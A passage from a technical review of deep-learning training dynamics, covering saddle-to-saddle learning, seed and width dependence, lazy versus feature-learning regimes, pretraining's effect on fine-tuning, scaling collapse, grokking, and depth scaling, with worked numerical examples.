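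Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a reasonable approximation to simulations of linear networks initialized with small random weights and of a network with a tanh nonlinearity. They warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that depth produces the plateaus, because a network without a hidden layer approaches each target exponentially from the start.

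Researchers now call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training lingers near one saddle point of the loss after another. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), when the initial weights have a small size ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ) and then moves to the next in a time of order one. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) covers a class of two-layer nonlinear networks whose target depends on a few directions in the input. For these networks, one eigendecomposition of a matrix computed from the data gives the order in which gradient descent finds the directions. Hebbar and Hubinger associate this kind of closed-form prediction with low path dependence, and here it applies to a network that learns features.

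The pattern can also occur without tiny initial weights. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that, from a standard random start, a related model still learns the simpler polynomial parts of its target first, though some neurons now grow at the expense of others. But the optimizer can change the order. According to *Minor First, Major Last* (2026), sharpness-aware minimization, which steers towards flat regions of the loss, gives minor features relatively more weight early in training and shifts towards major ones later.

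The theory is incomplete for realistic architectures. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the escape from the first saddle and notes that experiments have found several plateaus in deep ReLU networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that a proof for the entire course of training in deeper networks is an open problem.

### When the random start fixes the order

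Changing the growth law is enough to make the order of learning depend on the random seed again. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) studies models that learn a tensor, an array of numbers with three or more indices. The target is a sum of separate components, and each hidden unit can learn one of them.

In the matrix case, a small weight x grows at a rate proportional to x, so the time to learn a component depends only logarithmically on its starting value. With three indices, the rate is proportional to x². For balanced weights that start at x₀, the time to learn a component of strength s is then about 1/(s·x₀). If a component of strength 1 starts at 2x₀ and one of strength 1.7 starts at x₀, the weaker component is learned first, at about 0.50/x₀ compared with 0.59/x₀. Shrinking all the initial weights by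 the same factor multiplies both times by the same amount, so the weaker component is still learned first.

Yarotsky and colleagues prove that in this limit, hidden units pair with components in order of waiting time, shortest first. The random initialization and the component's strength set the waiting time for each possible pairing, and a pairing forms only if its unit and component are both still free.

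Whether the seed affects the final function depends on the number of hidden units. If there are at least as many units as components, the network eventually learns every component, and every seed gives the same final function. With fewer units, the network learns only as many components as it has units, and these need not be the strongest.

The main application is modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With complex-valued weights, the task splits into p components of equal strength, so the order in which the network learns them is completely random. In very large systems, the loss still follows a deterministic curve once time is appropriately rescaled. Two runs with half as many units as components would therefore have almost the same loss curve, but they would share only about half of the components they learned.

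### Noise that erases the starting point

The examples so far use gradient descent without noise. Adding noise and weight decay can remove all dependence on the starting point, even in a network that learns features. The main results are for mean-field Langevin dynamics, which describes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer in the 1/m scaling. Each neuron follows the gradient, shrinks towards zero through weight decay, and receives an independent random push at every moment. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (*Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, 2022) and Chizat (*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, 2022) proved that the distribution of neurons converges exponentially fast to the same limit wherever it starts.

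The result relies on treating the population as the unknown. The noisy dynamics minimize

training loss + ρ × (average squared weight) − T × (entropy of the population)

where ρ is the strength of weight decay and T that of the noise. Entropy measures how spread out the neurons are. If one mixes two populations half and half, the output is the average of their outputs, so for a convex loss the mixture does at least as well as the two do on average. The loss is therefore convex in the population, though not in the weights of individual neurons. The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex, which leaves room for only one minimum.

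The final population of neurons still depends on the data, and the neurons concentrate where they help fit the examples, so this is feature learning. At infinite width, the function they compute depends on neither the seed nor the training history. A temporary penalty or a mislabelled first phase changes the population, but the noise gradually erases the change.

How long that takes depends on how easily a neuron can wander between regions of weight space. The proofs express this through a log-Sobolev inequality, which bounds how slowly a noisy process forgets its start. Suppose the data can raise or lower the potential that a neuron moves in by at most B. A standard argument then shows that the objective approaches its minimum at a rate of at least

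4ρ·e^(−2B/T)

With B = 1 and T = 1, the guaranteed time is about 7 times what it would be with weight decay and noise alone. The factor is about 490 million at T = 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at T = 0.05. The bound is pessimistic for easy problems, but when neurons have to cross a barrier, the actual waiting time grows exponentially as the noise falls, and fitting data accurately requires low noise.

Chizat also considers lowering the noise gradually. If the noise falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log t, the loss approaches the lowest value possible without the noise term. On that schedule, the noise level at time 1,000 does not halve until time 1,000,000. The theorem also guarantees only the value of the loss. Once the noise is gone, several functions may share that value, and the theorem does not determine which one the network reaches.

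Practical training departs from the other assumptions too. The convexity argument covers networks with one hidden layer, and in deeper networks the output is no longer a simple average over neurons. The basic results require neurons with bounded outputs, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. The noise must also be equally strong in all directions and must persist. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from differences between examples and disappears when the network fits them all.

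In this limit, the final population depends only on the current data, so sufficiently long fine-tuning would erase everything the network had learned before. Fine-tuning does not do this in practice, which is why developers pretrain. The theorem shows that a network can learn features and still completely forget its earlier training, but practical fine-tuning evidently stops long before that point or falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

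### Noise that makes lazy networks learn features

Weaker kinds of noise can change the regime without erasing the effects of earlier training. In the diagonal network, gradient flow keeps uᵢvᵢ at a², but a discrete step of size η with error e multiplies it by 1 − 4η²xᵢ²e². Once the network fits its data, e is zero and the product stops shrinking, unless the trainer keeps adding random errors of ±1 to the labels. With this noise, η = 0.01 and xᵢ = 1, the product falls to about 2 per cent of its starting value in 10,000 steps. A network that started at a = 1 then behaves as if it had started near a = 0.14, much closer to the sparse regime.

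Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, prove a related result for a network whose layers are fully connected and start in the lazy scaling. The noisy labels make the output weights oscillate, and the oscillation gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. After

384√(log m) / (σ²η²√m)

steps, where σ is the size of the label noise, every neuron has left the lazy regime with high probability. Halving the learning rate therefore quadruples the time. In a second phase, the neurons line up with the true solution.

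The escape theorem counts a neuron as lazy only if its weights have moved by no more than 1/√m. At width m = 10,000 that is about 1 per cent of their initial length, so a network can leave the lazy regime in this sense without its features changing much. The evidence for substantial change comes from the second phase and from experiments. In a ResNet-18, a standard image network, random label flips during training raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 1.5 percentage points, and the trained networks kept more of their accuracy after pruning. Zhang and colleagues report a similar move out of the lazy regime under sharpness-aware minimization. A network that starts lazy may therefore not stay lazy, but none of these results test whether noise makes runs with different histories agree.

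### How pretraining changes the bias of fine-tuning

In the two-phase example, training on A changed both the function and the features that later training started from. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) separate these two changes in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They pretrain a diagonal linear network with distinct first-layer and output weights. They then keep the first layer, reset the output weights, and rebalance the network so that its function is zero again, which means any remaining effect of pretraining must come from the features.

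Fine-tuning then provably selects the solution with the smallest total penalty, summed over coordinates. Each coordinate's penalty depends on a number k that grows with the size of the coefficient pretraining learned there. If √k is large compared with the new coefficient z, the penalty is about z²/(2√k), so reusing coordinates that pretraining relied on adds little penalty. If √k is small compared with z, the penalty is close to the absolute value of z and favours sparse solutions.

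The table applies their formula to example B, with the output weights reset to zero. In each coordinate, the overall scale is the sum of the two layers' squared initial weights.

| Coefficients after pretraining | Overall scale | Layers at the start of pretraining | Weights after fine-tuning on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.001 | Equal | (0.031, 0.984) |
| (1, 0) | 0.001 | Equal | (1.965, 0.017) |
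| (1, 0) | 0.001 | First layer much smaller | (0.442, 0.779) |
| (1, 0) | 100 | Equal | (0.400, 0.800) |

The first two networks both compute the zero function when fine-tuning begins, and they train on the same example. They reach nearly opposite solutions only because their features differ. In the third row, the first layer starts with 0.05 per cent of the overall scale, and pretraining puts most of the learned coefficient into the output weights. The reset discards those weights, so pretraining has a much weaker effect. In the last row, the initial weights are so large that pretraining hardly changes them, and fine-tuning gives the ordinary lazy solution.

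Anguita and colleagues also find a trade-off between how strongly the penalty depends on pretraining and how sparse its preference is. They measure dependence from 0 (none) to −1 (full), and sparsity from 1 for the absolute value to 2 for the square. The sum always lies between 1 and 2, so full dependence on pretraining is possible only with a quadratic penalty, which means that fine-tuning is lazy and uses the features it was given. A network that keeps learning new features during fine-tuning relies less on the old ones. In this model, history dependence is strongest when pretraining learns features and fine-tuning doesn't. Yang and Hu's theorem that pretraining leaves nothing useful in the lazy limit is consistent with this, because it assumes that pretraining was lazy too.

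The formula depends only on the coefficients at the end of pretraining and the scales set at initialization, so the order in which pretraining learned the coefficients makes no difference. This holds because gradient flow conserves the scales. Large steps and noisy labels don't conserve them, as the shrinking product in the previous example shows, so with either one the result could depend on more of the pretraining run than its final coefficients.

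To test the theory in a realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image set and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the initial weights reduced it, as the theory predicts. The individual settings for the earlier layers did not always rank consistently, though those differences were not statistically significant. The experiments also did not control how much the tasks had in common, which is crucial in the theory. They support the claim that the initial scales affect how well fine-tuning generalizes, but they did not compare networks that were pretrained differently and then fine-tuned on the same task.

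## How much runs with different seeds differ at finite width

A feature-learning network, or a lazy network that starts from the zero function, computes the same function for every seed only when it is infinitely wide. Practical networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, so some differences between seeds remain. Theory predicts how fast these differences shrink as a network widens, and researchers have tested the prediction on networks up to several thousand neurons wide.

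### Why the variance falls as one over width

Both limits replace an average over m randomly drawn neurons with its expected value. If one neuron's contribution has variance v, the average of m independent contributions has variance v/m, so its typical distance from the expected value is √(v/m).

In a lazy network, this variation enters through the kernel. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of the earlier sections, the kernel value of a length-1 input with itself is an average of m terms with mean 1 and variance 3. Its standard deviation across seeds is therefore √(3/m), which is 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000. Suppose the network subtracts its initial function, keeps its starting kernel, and trains on a single example x₁ with correct output 1. After training, its prediction on a new input x, 60° from x₁, is K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), which is 0.471 at infinite width. The standard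 deviation of this prediction across seeds is about 0.066 at width 100 and 0.0066 at width 10,000.

In a feature-learning network, the neurons are still close to independent draws after each training step, but they all respond to the same error. A chance deviation in the output therefore changes how every neuron moves, which changes the output again. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate the effect of this feedback and find that the leading term in the variance is still proportional to 1/m.

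### The bias of narrow networks

Averaging the outputs of many networks of the same width removes the variance, but the average can still differ from the output of an infinitely wide network. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, call this gap the bias of narrower width. All seeds share this bias, so it is not seed dependence, but it makes a narrow network a poor guide to a wide one.

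The example above shows where such a bias can come from. If training stops at time 2, the error on the training example is e^(−2K), where K is its kernel value with itself. At infinite width, K = 1 and the error is 0.135. At width 100, K varies with the seed, and runs with a smaller K learn more slowly. Because the exponential curve is steeper at smaller K, the slow runs raise the average error more than the fast runs lower it, and the average rises to 0.143.

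| Network | Squared error at time 2 |
|---|---|
| Infinite width | 0.0183 |
| Average output of very many networks of width 100 | 0.0206 |
| One network of width 100, on average | 0.0230 |

Averaging removes the variance of 0.0024 and leaves a bias of 0.0023. In this example both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, so they remain comparable in size as the network widens.

### The same scaling in both regimes

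Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measured the variance across seeds in lazy and feature-learning networks. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort images of clothing into two groups, and varied the output scale α across 11 orders of magnitude. They subtracted each network's initial function from its output, which removed the part of the lazy networks' variance that does not shrink with width.

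In their set-up, training is lazy when α√m is large and learns features when it is small. Widening the networks at a fixed α would therefore have made training lazier, so they held α√m fixed instead. They trained with 20 seeds at each setting, and the variance across seeds of the outputs on test images fell as 1/m in both regimes. They used 1,000 training images for this measurement because with 10,000 the pattern appears only in wider networks.

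The average of 20 networks had almost the same test error at every width. So on this task the networks had very little bias, and wider ones did better because their outputs varied less. Increasing the depth from three hidden layers to nine also barely changed the error of the average but made individual networks worse, so depth probably increases the variance.

The regime affects the size of the variance but not how it scales with width. The variance grew sharply when α√m was below about 10⁻⁴, far into the feature-learning regime. Geiger and colleagues did not explain the increase.

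### When seed variance limits performance

More training data can make the differences between seeds a larger share of the test error. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied this with ReLU networks that learned polynomials. For each setting in their main experiments, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 random training sets with 20 random initializations. They found the number of training examples at which variance across initializations accounted for half of the test error.

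This number grew only as √m. For their polynomials, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/n² with n training examples, while the variance is of order 1/m. The two are equal when n is about √m, or 100 examples for a network of width 10,000, ignoring constant factors. On harder tasks the infinite-width error falls more slowly, so it takes more examples for the variance to dominate. If the error falls as n^(−β), the two are equal at about m^(1/β) examples. At width 10,000, that is 10,000 examples for β = 1 and 100 million for β = 0.5.

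Feature learning delayed the crossover. For any amount of data, networks with a small output scale had less variance across seeds than lazy ones. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that training adds a large component to the kernel in the direction of the targets. The data determine this component, so it is nearly the same for every seed, and it outweighs the random initial kernel. In wide image networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that averaging several networks helped lazy networks more than feature-learning ones.

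### How feature learning changes the variance

A two-layer linear network shows how training can reduce differences between kernels. Suppose its output starts at 0 and it trains on one example whose correct output is 1. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations, with small steps, K² − 4γ²f² stays constant, where K is the kernel, f is the output and γ is the feature-learning strength. A kernel that starts at K₀ therefore ends at √(K₀² + 4γ²). The table shows three seeds whose kernels start up to 10 per cent from the average.

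| Feature-learning strength γ | Final kernel, K₀ = 1.8 | Final kernel, K₀ = 2 | Final kernel, K₀ = 2.2 | Spread around the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lazy) | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 | ±10% |
| 1 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 2.97 | ±5% |
| 5 | 10.16 | 10.20 | 10.24 | ±0.4% |

Training adds the same amount, 4γ², to the square of every seed's kernel. The larger this amount is, the less the starting value matters.

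Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their theory with 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The variance of the output on that example rose at first, because some networks learned faster than others, and then fell to zero as they all fitted the example. On a test input the variance did not return to zero, but it ended lower in networks with stronger feature learning.

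In deep networks, random differences between runs accumulate across layers because each layer's kernel depends on the kernel of the layer below. In linear networks of depth 4, stronger feature learning widened the gap in kernel variance between layers and could produce a higher peak in the variance of the training error. But it also made the kernels larger, enough that their variance fell relative to their squared size. This relative variance matters more for a prediction like K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁), which does not change if both kernel values grow by the same factor.

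The theory is a leading-order approximation for wide networks, derived with methods from physics and not fully proved. It also becomes less accurate as the number of training examples n grows. The total variance of the training outputs is of order n/m, where m is the network's width, and the approximation breaks down when n is comparable to m. For realistic data sets, n is usually far larger than m.

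Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. The narrow networks learned more slowly, and averaging the eight networks at each width did not remove the delay. When Bordelon and Pehlevan rescaled training time by a width-dependent factor, the loss curves of the averaged networks coincided. Much of the bias in these networks was therefore a difference in learning speed.

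*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) directly measured the distance to the infinite-width limit in a much simpler model, using 100 seeds and widths from 64 to 65,536. Networks in µP stayed closer to their limit than networks in the lazy or standard scaling, though the comparison covered at most ten training steps.

### Agreement across widths in realistic networks

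Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of practical width already behave like their infinite-width limit in µP. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network on these tasks, so they used their widest network as a stand-in and checked that the difference between successive widths kept shrinking. Most of their experiments were close to online training, where the network sees each example only once and so cannot memorize a small data set.

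| Task | Training | Width needed for near agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, generated images similar to CIFAR-10 | One pass through 5 million images | About 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | Four passes, with heavy random alteration of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | One pass | About 4,000 |

All of these widths were within the range practitioners used in 2023. On CIFAR-5m, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training. On the harder tasks, their losses agreed early in training, but the narrower networks later fell behind, starting with the narrowest.

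The agreement extended beyond the loss. Vyas and colleagues found that as width increased, a network's output for the correct answer on individual test inputs moved steadily closer to the widest network's output. The similarities between inputs in the hidden layers also converged, as did the attention matrices, which describe how much a language model draws on each earlier word. In image networks, training changed the distribution of neuron activity from a bell curve to a different shape that was nearly the same at every width. The networks were therefore learning similar features, which the lazy limit cannot explain.

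These results are also evidence about seeds, because networks of different widths cannot start from the same weights. If their predictions agree, they cannot depend much on the random draw of initial weights. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of data order. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, individual batches caused small bumps in the loss that lined up across widths, which would not happen if each network had seen the data in a different order.

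Bias was usually the larger cause of disagreement between the networks. A single wide network outperformed an average of many narrower ones, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues traced part of this gap to the tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues were about the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along patterns with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

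Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed a power law in the width, with exponents that differed between tasks and were clearly not 1. The leading-order theory predicts an exponent of 1 for every task, so it does not describe this stage of training.

When networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the training loss also failed to converge across widths, even for the widest networks, and neither its bias nor its variance went to zero. The test error did converge. When half of the labels in a smaller subset were wrong, the variance became much larger, and some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones.

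The tests covered only inputs similar to the training data. Even on those inputs, the average difference between two networks can be small when they disagree greatly on a few. If two networks agreed exactly except on one test input in 10,000, where their outputs differed by 10, their root-mean-square difference would be only 0.1. On inputs far from the training data, the networks could disagree more often without affecting these measurements.

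The experiments also did not test history dependence, because all the networks compared had followed the same training procedure. As in the earlier linear example, networks that share a history can agree even when that history has changed the result.

### Loss curves that collapse across model sizes

Vyas and colleagues limited their conclusions to a fixed training time. Developers usually train larger models for longer, which gives small differences more time to accumulate. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when model size and training time grow together. The researchers trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the pixels of generated images, each for roughly the time that makes best use of its computing budget.

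They then rescaled each loss curve:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, L(x) is the loss at that point, and L₀ is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The rescaled curves of the different models were nearly identical, which Qiu and colleagues call scaling collapse.

A simple formula explains much of this. With a constant learning rate, the avoidable loss of a model with p parameters after t training tokens is roughly t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), leaving out constants. The best use of computing power keeps the first term at r = ν/μ times the second at the end of training. Substituting this into the rescaled loss gives

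ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

Model size cancels out, so with r = 1 and μ = 0.5, for example, the avoidable loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value for a model of any size.

When the learning rate fell to zero over the run, the rescaled loss curves of different models differed by less than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different seeds. Part of this agreement comes from the rescaling, so it is weaker evidence against seed dependence than it seems. A run with a slightly high loss near the end of training usually finishes with a slightly high loss too, and dividing by the run's own final loss cancels most of that difference. The rescaled curves would therefore agree just as closely even if seeds ended at noticeably different losses.

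Later studies found collapse in larger models. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at Cerebras (2025) trained language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Their curves collapsed when the models shared the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same optimizer averaging time as a fraction of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models differed from one another in the last two respects, and their published curves did not collapse. *Abra* (2026) reports collapse in six image-generating diffusion models. After the first 15 per cent of training, the differences between model sizes were no larger than the noise between runs.

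Collapse shows that training can progress at a predictable rate across model sizes, but it is weaker evidence about the learned function than the comparisons by Vyas and colleagues. It concerns only the average loss, and models with the same average loss can give different outputs. Models of different sizes in a collapsing family also compute different functions, since the larger ones reach a lower loss.

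Recent work may explain part of that gap in loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes a component of the loss that remains however long a model trains and falls as one over width, because a narrow model cannot represent every concept separately. This component would be present whatever the seed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews the underlying argument, by Liu and colleagues. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so concepts that share a space interfere less in a wider model. In openly available language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, but the review cautions that this match does not establish the mechanism.

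### Differences between seeds in language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much final loss varied between runs of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to show which source matters more. If the two sources acted independently, though, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation.

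Even so, averaging the predictions of such models lowered the loss. Averaging identical predictions would not have changed it, so models with nearly equal losses must have differed on individual tokens.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured differences between runs by comparing the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, while smaller ones did not. Models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and grammatical words than on rare tokens and content words.

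In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across seeds, even when the data order was fixed. Their perplexity, a measure based on average loss, was relatively stable.

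## How far practical networks are from the lazy regime

The formula for lazy training describes a practical network only if its kernel stays nearly fixed during training. Researchers have tested this in image classifiers since about 2019, and more recently in language models. The kernel usually changes a great deal when a network trains from random weights, but it barely changes in some later stages of language-model training.

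### How researchers measure laziness

One approach is to compute the kernel matrix on a fixed set of inputs at two points in training and compare the results. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use the kernel distance

S = 1 − Tr(KK′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here Tr(KK′) is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If training changes the kernel from [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] to [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 1]], the distance is 0.035. Doubling every entry gives a distance of zero, which is reasonable because it doubles the speed of lazy training without changing the end point.

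However, the kernel can change in important ways even when this distance is small. In the handwritten-digit example of Jacot and colleagues, the kernel's largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the second largest. If training kept the pattern with the largest eigenvalue and replaced the next two with entirely new ones, the distance between the kernels before and after training would be only about 0.0009. But the first pattern mostly sets the average output, and the others distinguish between digits.

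Researchers also measure changes in the hidden layers directly, for instance by counting how many ReLUs have switched on or off for each input.

A third approach compares the network with its linearization. The stricter version trains the linearized model separately and checks whether it makes the same predictions as the network. Another version, which needs less compute, evaluates the linearized model at the weights from ordinary training. This tests whether the linear approximation is accurate at those weights, but not whether training the linearized model would have reached them.

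### The first tests on image classifiers

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* compared the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with that of their exact lazy limits. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer and trained without data augmentation or batch normalization. The table gives test accuracies with and without a final pooling step that averages each feature over the whole image.

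| Layers | Network, no pooling | Lazy limit, no pooling | Network, pooling | Lazy limit, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best network beat the best kernel by about 6 percentage points. Without pooling, the networks gained over 15 points from depth, while the lazy limit gained almost nothing. At 21 layers the network was 11.5 points ahead, so it must have learned something the fixed kernel could not express. At 6 layers the scores were close, but the predictions could still differ, so the close scores are not evidence that the network was lazy.

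The paper also found that approximating the kernel with the gradients of a finite network can reduce accuracy by about 5 per cent, even on the simple task of telling aeroplanes from cars. Part of a gap between a network and its linearization may therefore come from noise in the random initial kernel rather than from feature learning.

Other early comparisons disagreed, according to *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020). Lee and colleagues found that a wide residual network behaved much like its linearization, but the network appears to have reached less than 80 per cent accuracy on its training data, and a gap in test accuracy seemed to open near the end of training. Chizat and colleagues found a large gap in test performance for two standard image networks widened six- and sevenfold.

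Fort and colleagues tracked how the kernel changed as they trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, steady rate for the rest of training. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the usual late reductions in learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

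To test whether these changes mattered, they trained the full network for a while, linearized it, and continued training the linearized model. Linearizing after 3 or 4 epochs cut the final error to a third or less of what the initial kernel gave. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same performance as training the full network to the end. The initial kernel is therefore a poor predictor of how these networks perform, although a kernel taken less than halfway through training can account for their final accuracy.

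### Why standard scaling does not make real networks lazy

Finite width and large steps may explain why networks with the standard scaling learn features even though their infinite-width limit is lazy. Either can cause feature learning on its own.

A small network shows why the learning rate matters. Take one hidden layer with no nonlinearity, and a single training input of 1 with correct output 0. The output is f = u·v/√m, where u and v each contain m weights. The kernel is K = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, which starts near 2 if the weights are standard normal draws. With loss ½f², one step of gradient descent gives exactly

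f ← f(1 − ηK + η²f²/m)

K ← K + (ηf²/m)(ηK − 4)

If ηK is below 2, the error f shrinks at every step, so the terms divided by m stay negligible in a wide network and the kernel K hardly changes. If ηK is between 2 and 4, the linearized model diverges. The network's error also grows at first, but when f² becomes comparable to m, the update in the second equation reduces K by an order-one amount. Once ηK falls below 2, the error can shrink and training converges.

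For m = 10,000 and an initial output of 1, the results are as follows.

| Learning rate | Initial ηK | Largest output during training | Final kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 | about 57 | about 0.15 |

A wider network would still undergo this change. At the higher rate the error roughly doubles with each step, so the change happens after a number of steps proportional to log m. The lazy limit excludes it because the theory assumes a learning rate below the threshold. Fort and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lewkowycz and colleagues, who found that even infinitely wide networks can outperform lazy training when the learning rate exceeds such a threshold. In practice, people choose the learning rate that works best at the width they are using, and that rate may not keep training lazy.

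Finite width also matters by itself. Fort and colleagues repeated their comparison using a very low learning rate for the remaining training. In the first few epochs, the full network still did better than its linearization, so large steps could not explain the whole difference. After that, the two performed about equally. The standard ResNet20 has only 16 to 64 channels per layer, so corrections of order 1/√m are 12 to 25 per cent before constant factors.

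### Grokking as a late change of regime

In these image networks, the kernel changed early, and training at a low learning rate was nearly linear after that. *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes that grokking follows the opposite order. In this account, the network first fits its training data lazily, using initial features that are poorly suited to the task, and generalizes only later, once it has learned better features. Increasing the output scale α, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay before generalization.

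Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that this explanation does not apply to transformers learning modular addition. They first object to using the output scale to control how lazy training is. With squared loss, multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradient by about α², so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps the same size. Singh and colleagues used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam already divides out the size of the gradient, so with α = 10 the extra division makes each step about 100 times smaller. Common implementations of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so weight decay also becomes 100 times weaker.

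A lower learning rate and weaker weight decay each delay generalization in this task. Singh and colleagues found that larger values of α delayed grokking, as in the earlier work, when they divided the learning rate by α², but sped it up when they held the learning rate fixed.

Singh and colleagues' other objection is that the effective rank of the features on training examples, which measures how many independent directions the features use, changed continuously during training. This suggests that the network was already learning features while it memorized the data. The evidence is weaker than a direct test, because a changing rank does not show how much the changes in the features contributed to the fit, and the experiments did not compare the network with its linearization. They also limit their conclusions to modular addition with adaptive optimizers. The lazy-to-feature-learning explanation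 may still be right for the squared-loss networks it was first proposed for.

Architecture also affected when networks generalized. Networks that normalized the input to their feedforward layer, which processes each token separately, generalized soonest. Networks that normalized only the queries and keys of the attention layer failed to generalize within 10,000 epochs. The main variants took very different amounts of time but all reached the same type of periodic solution.

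### Pretraining and laziness in depth

Comparisons across widths by Vyas and colleagues indicate that language models learn features during pretraining. But *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that individual layers can become lazy as a network gets deeper, even if the network is scaled correctly with width.

A transformer is a residual network, in which each block adds its output to a running vector h instead of replacing it:

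hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) F(hₗ)

Here L is the number of blocks, and α is now an exponent that controls how much each block contributes. Suppose that h is a single number and F(h) = w₂w₁h. When training changes the two weights by Δw₁ and Δw₂, the block's contribution changes by

L^(−α) (w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂) h

Only the first two terms are linear in the weight changes. For the L blocks together to change h by an order-one amount, each must contribute about 1/L, so its weights must move by about L^(α−1). The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude for 100 blocks.

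| Quantity | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of each block | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each weight | 0.1 | 1 |
| Linear change, all blocks together | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear change, all blocks together | 0.1 | 1 |

With α = ½, each block becomes linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. The whole network is still not lazy, because h and the inputs to later blocks change by an order-one amount. Only α = 1 keeps every block nonlinear at any depth, and Dey and colleagues call the resulting scaling CompleteP.

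They compared these scalings in language models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. They tuned the learning rate and other settings on two-layer models, then reused them for the deep ones.

| Scaling | Loss, 32 layers (best shape) | Compute relative to µP | Loss, 179 layers | Compute relative to µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| µP, no depth factor | 2.302 | | 2.386 | |
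| α = ½ | 2.326 | 19.6% more | 2.417 | 23.7% more |
| α = 1 (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 11.8% less | 2.330 | 34.4% less |

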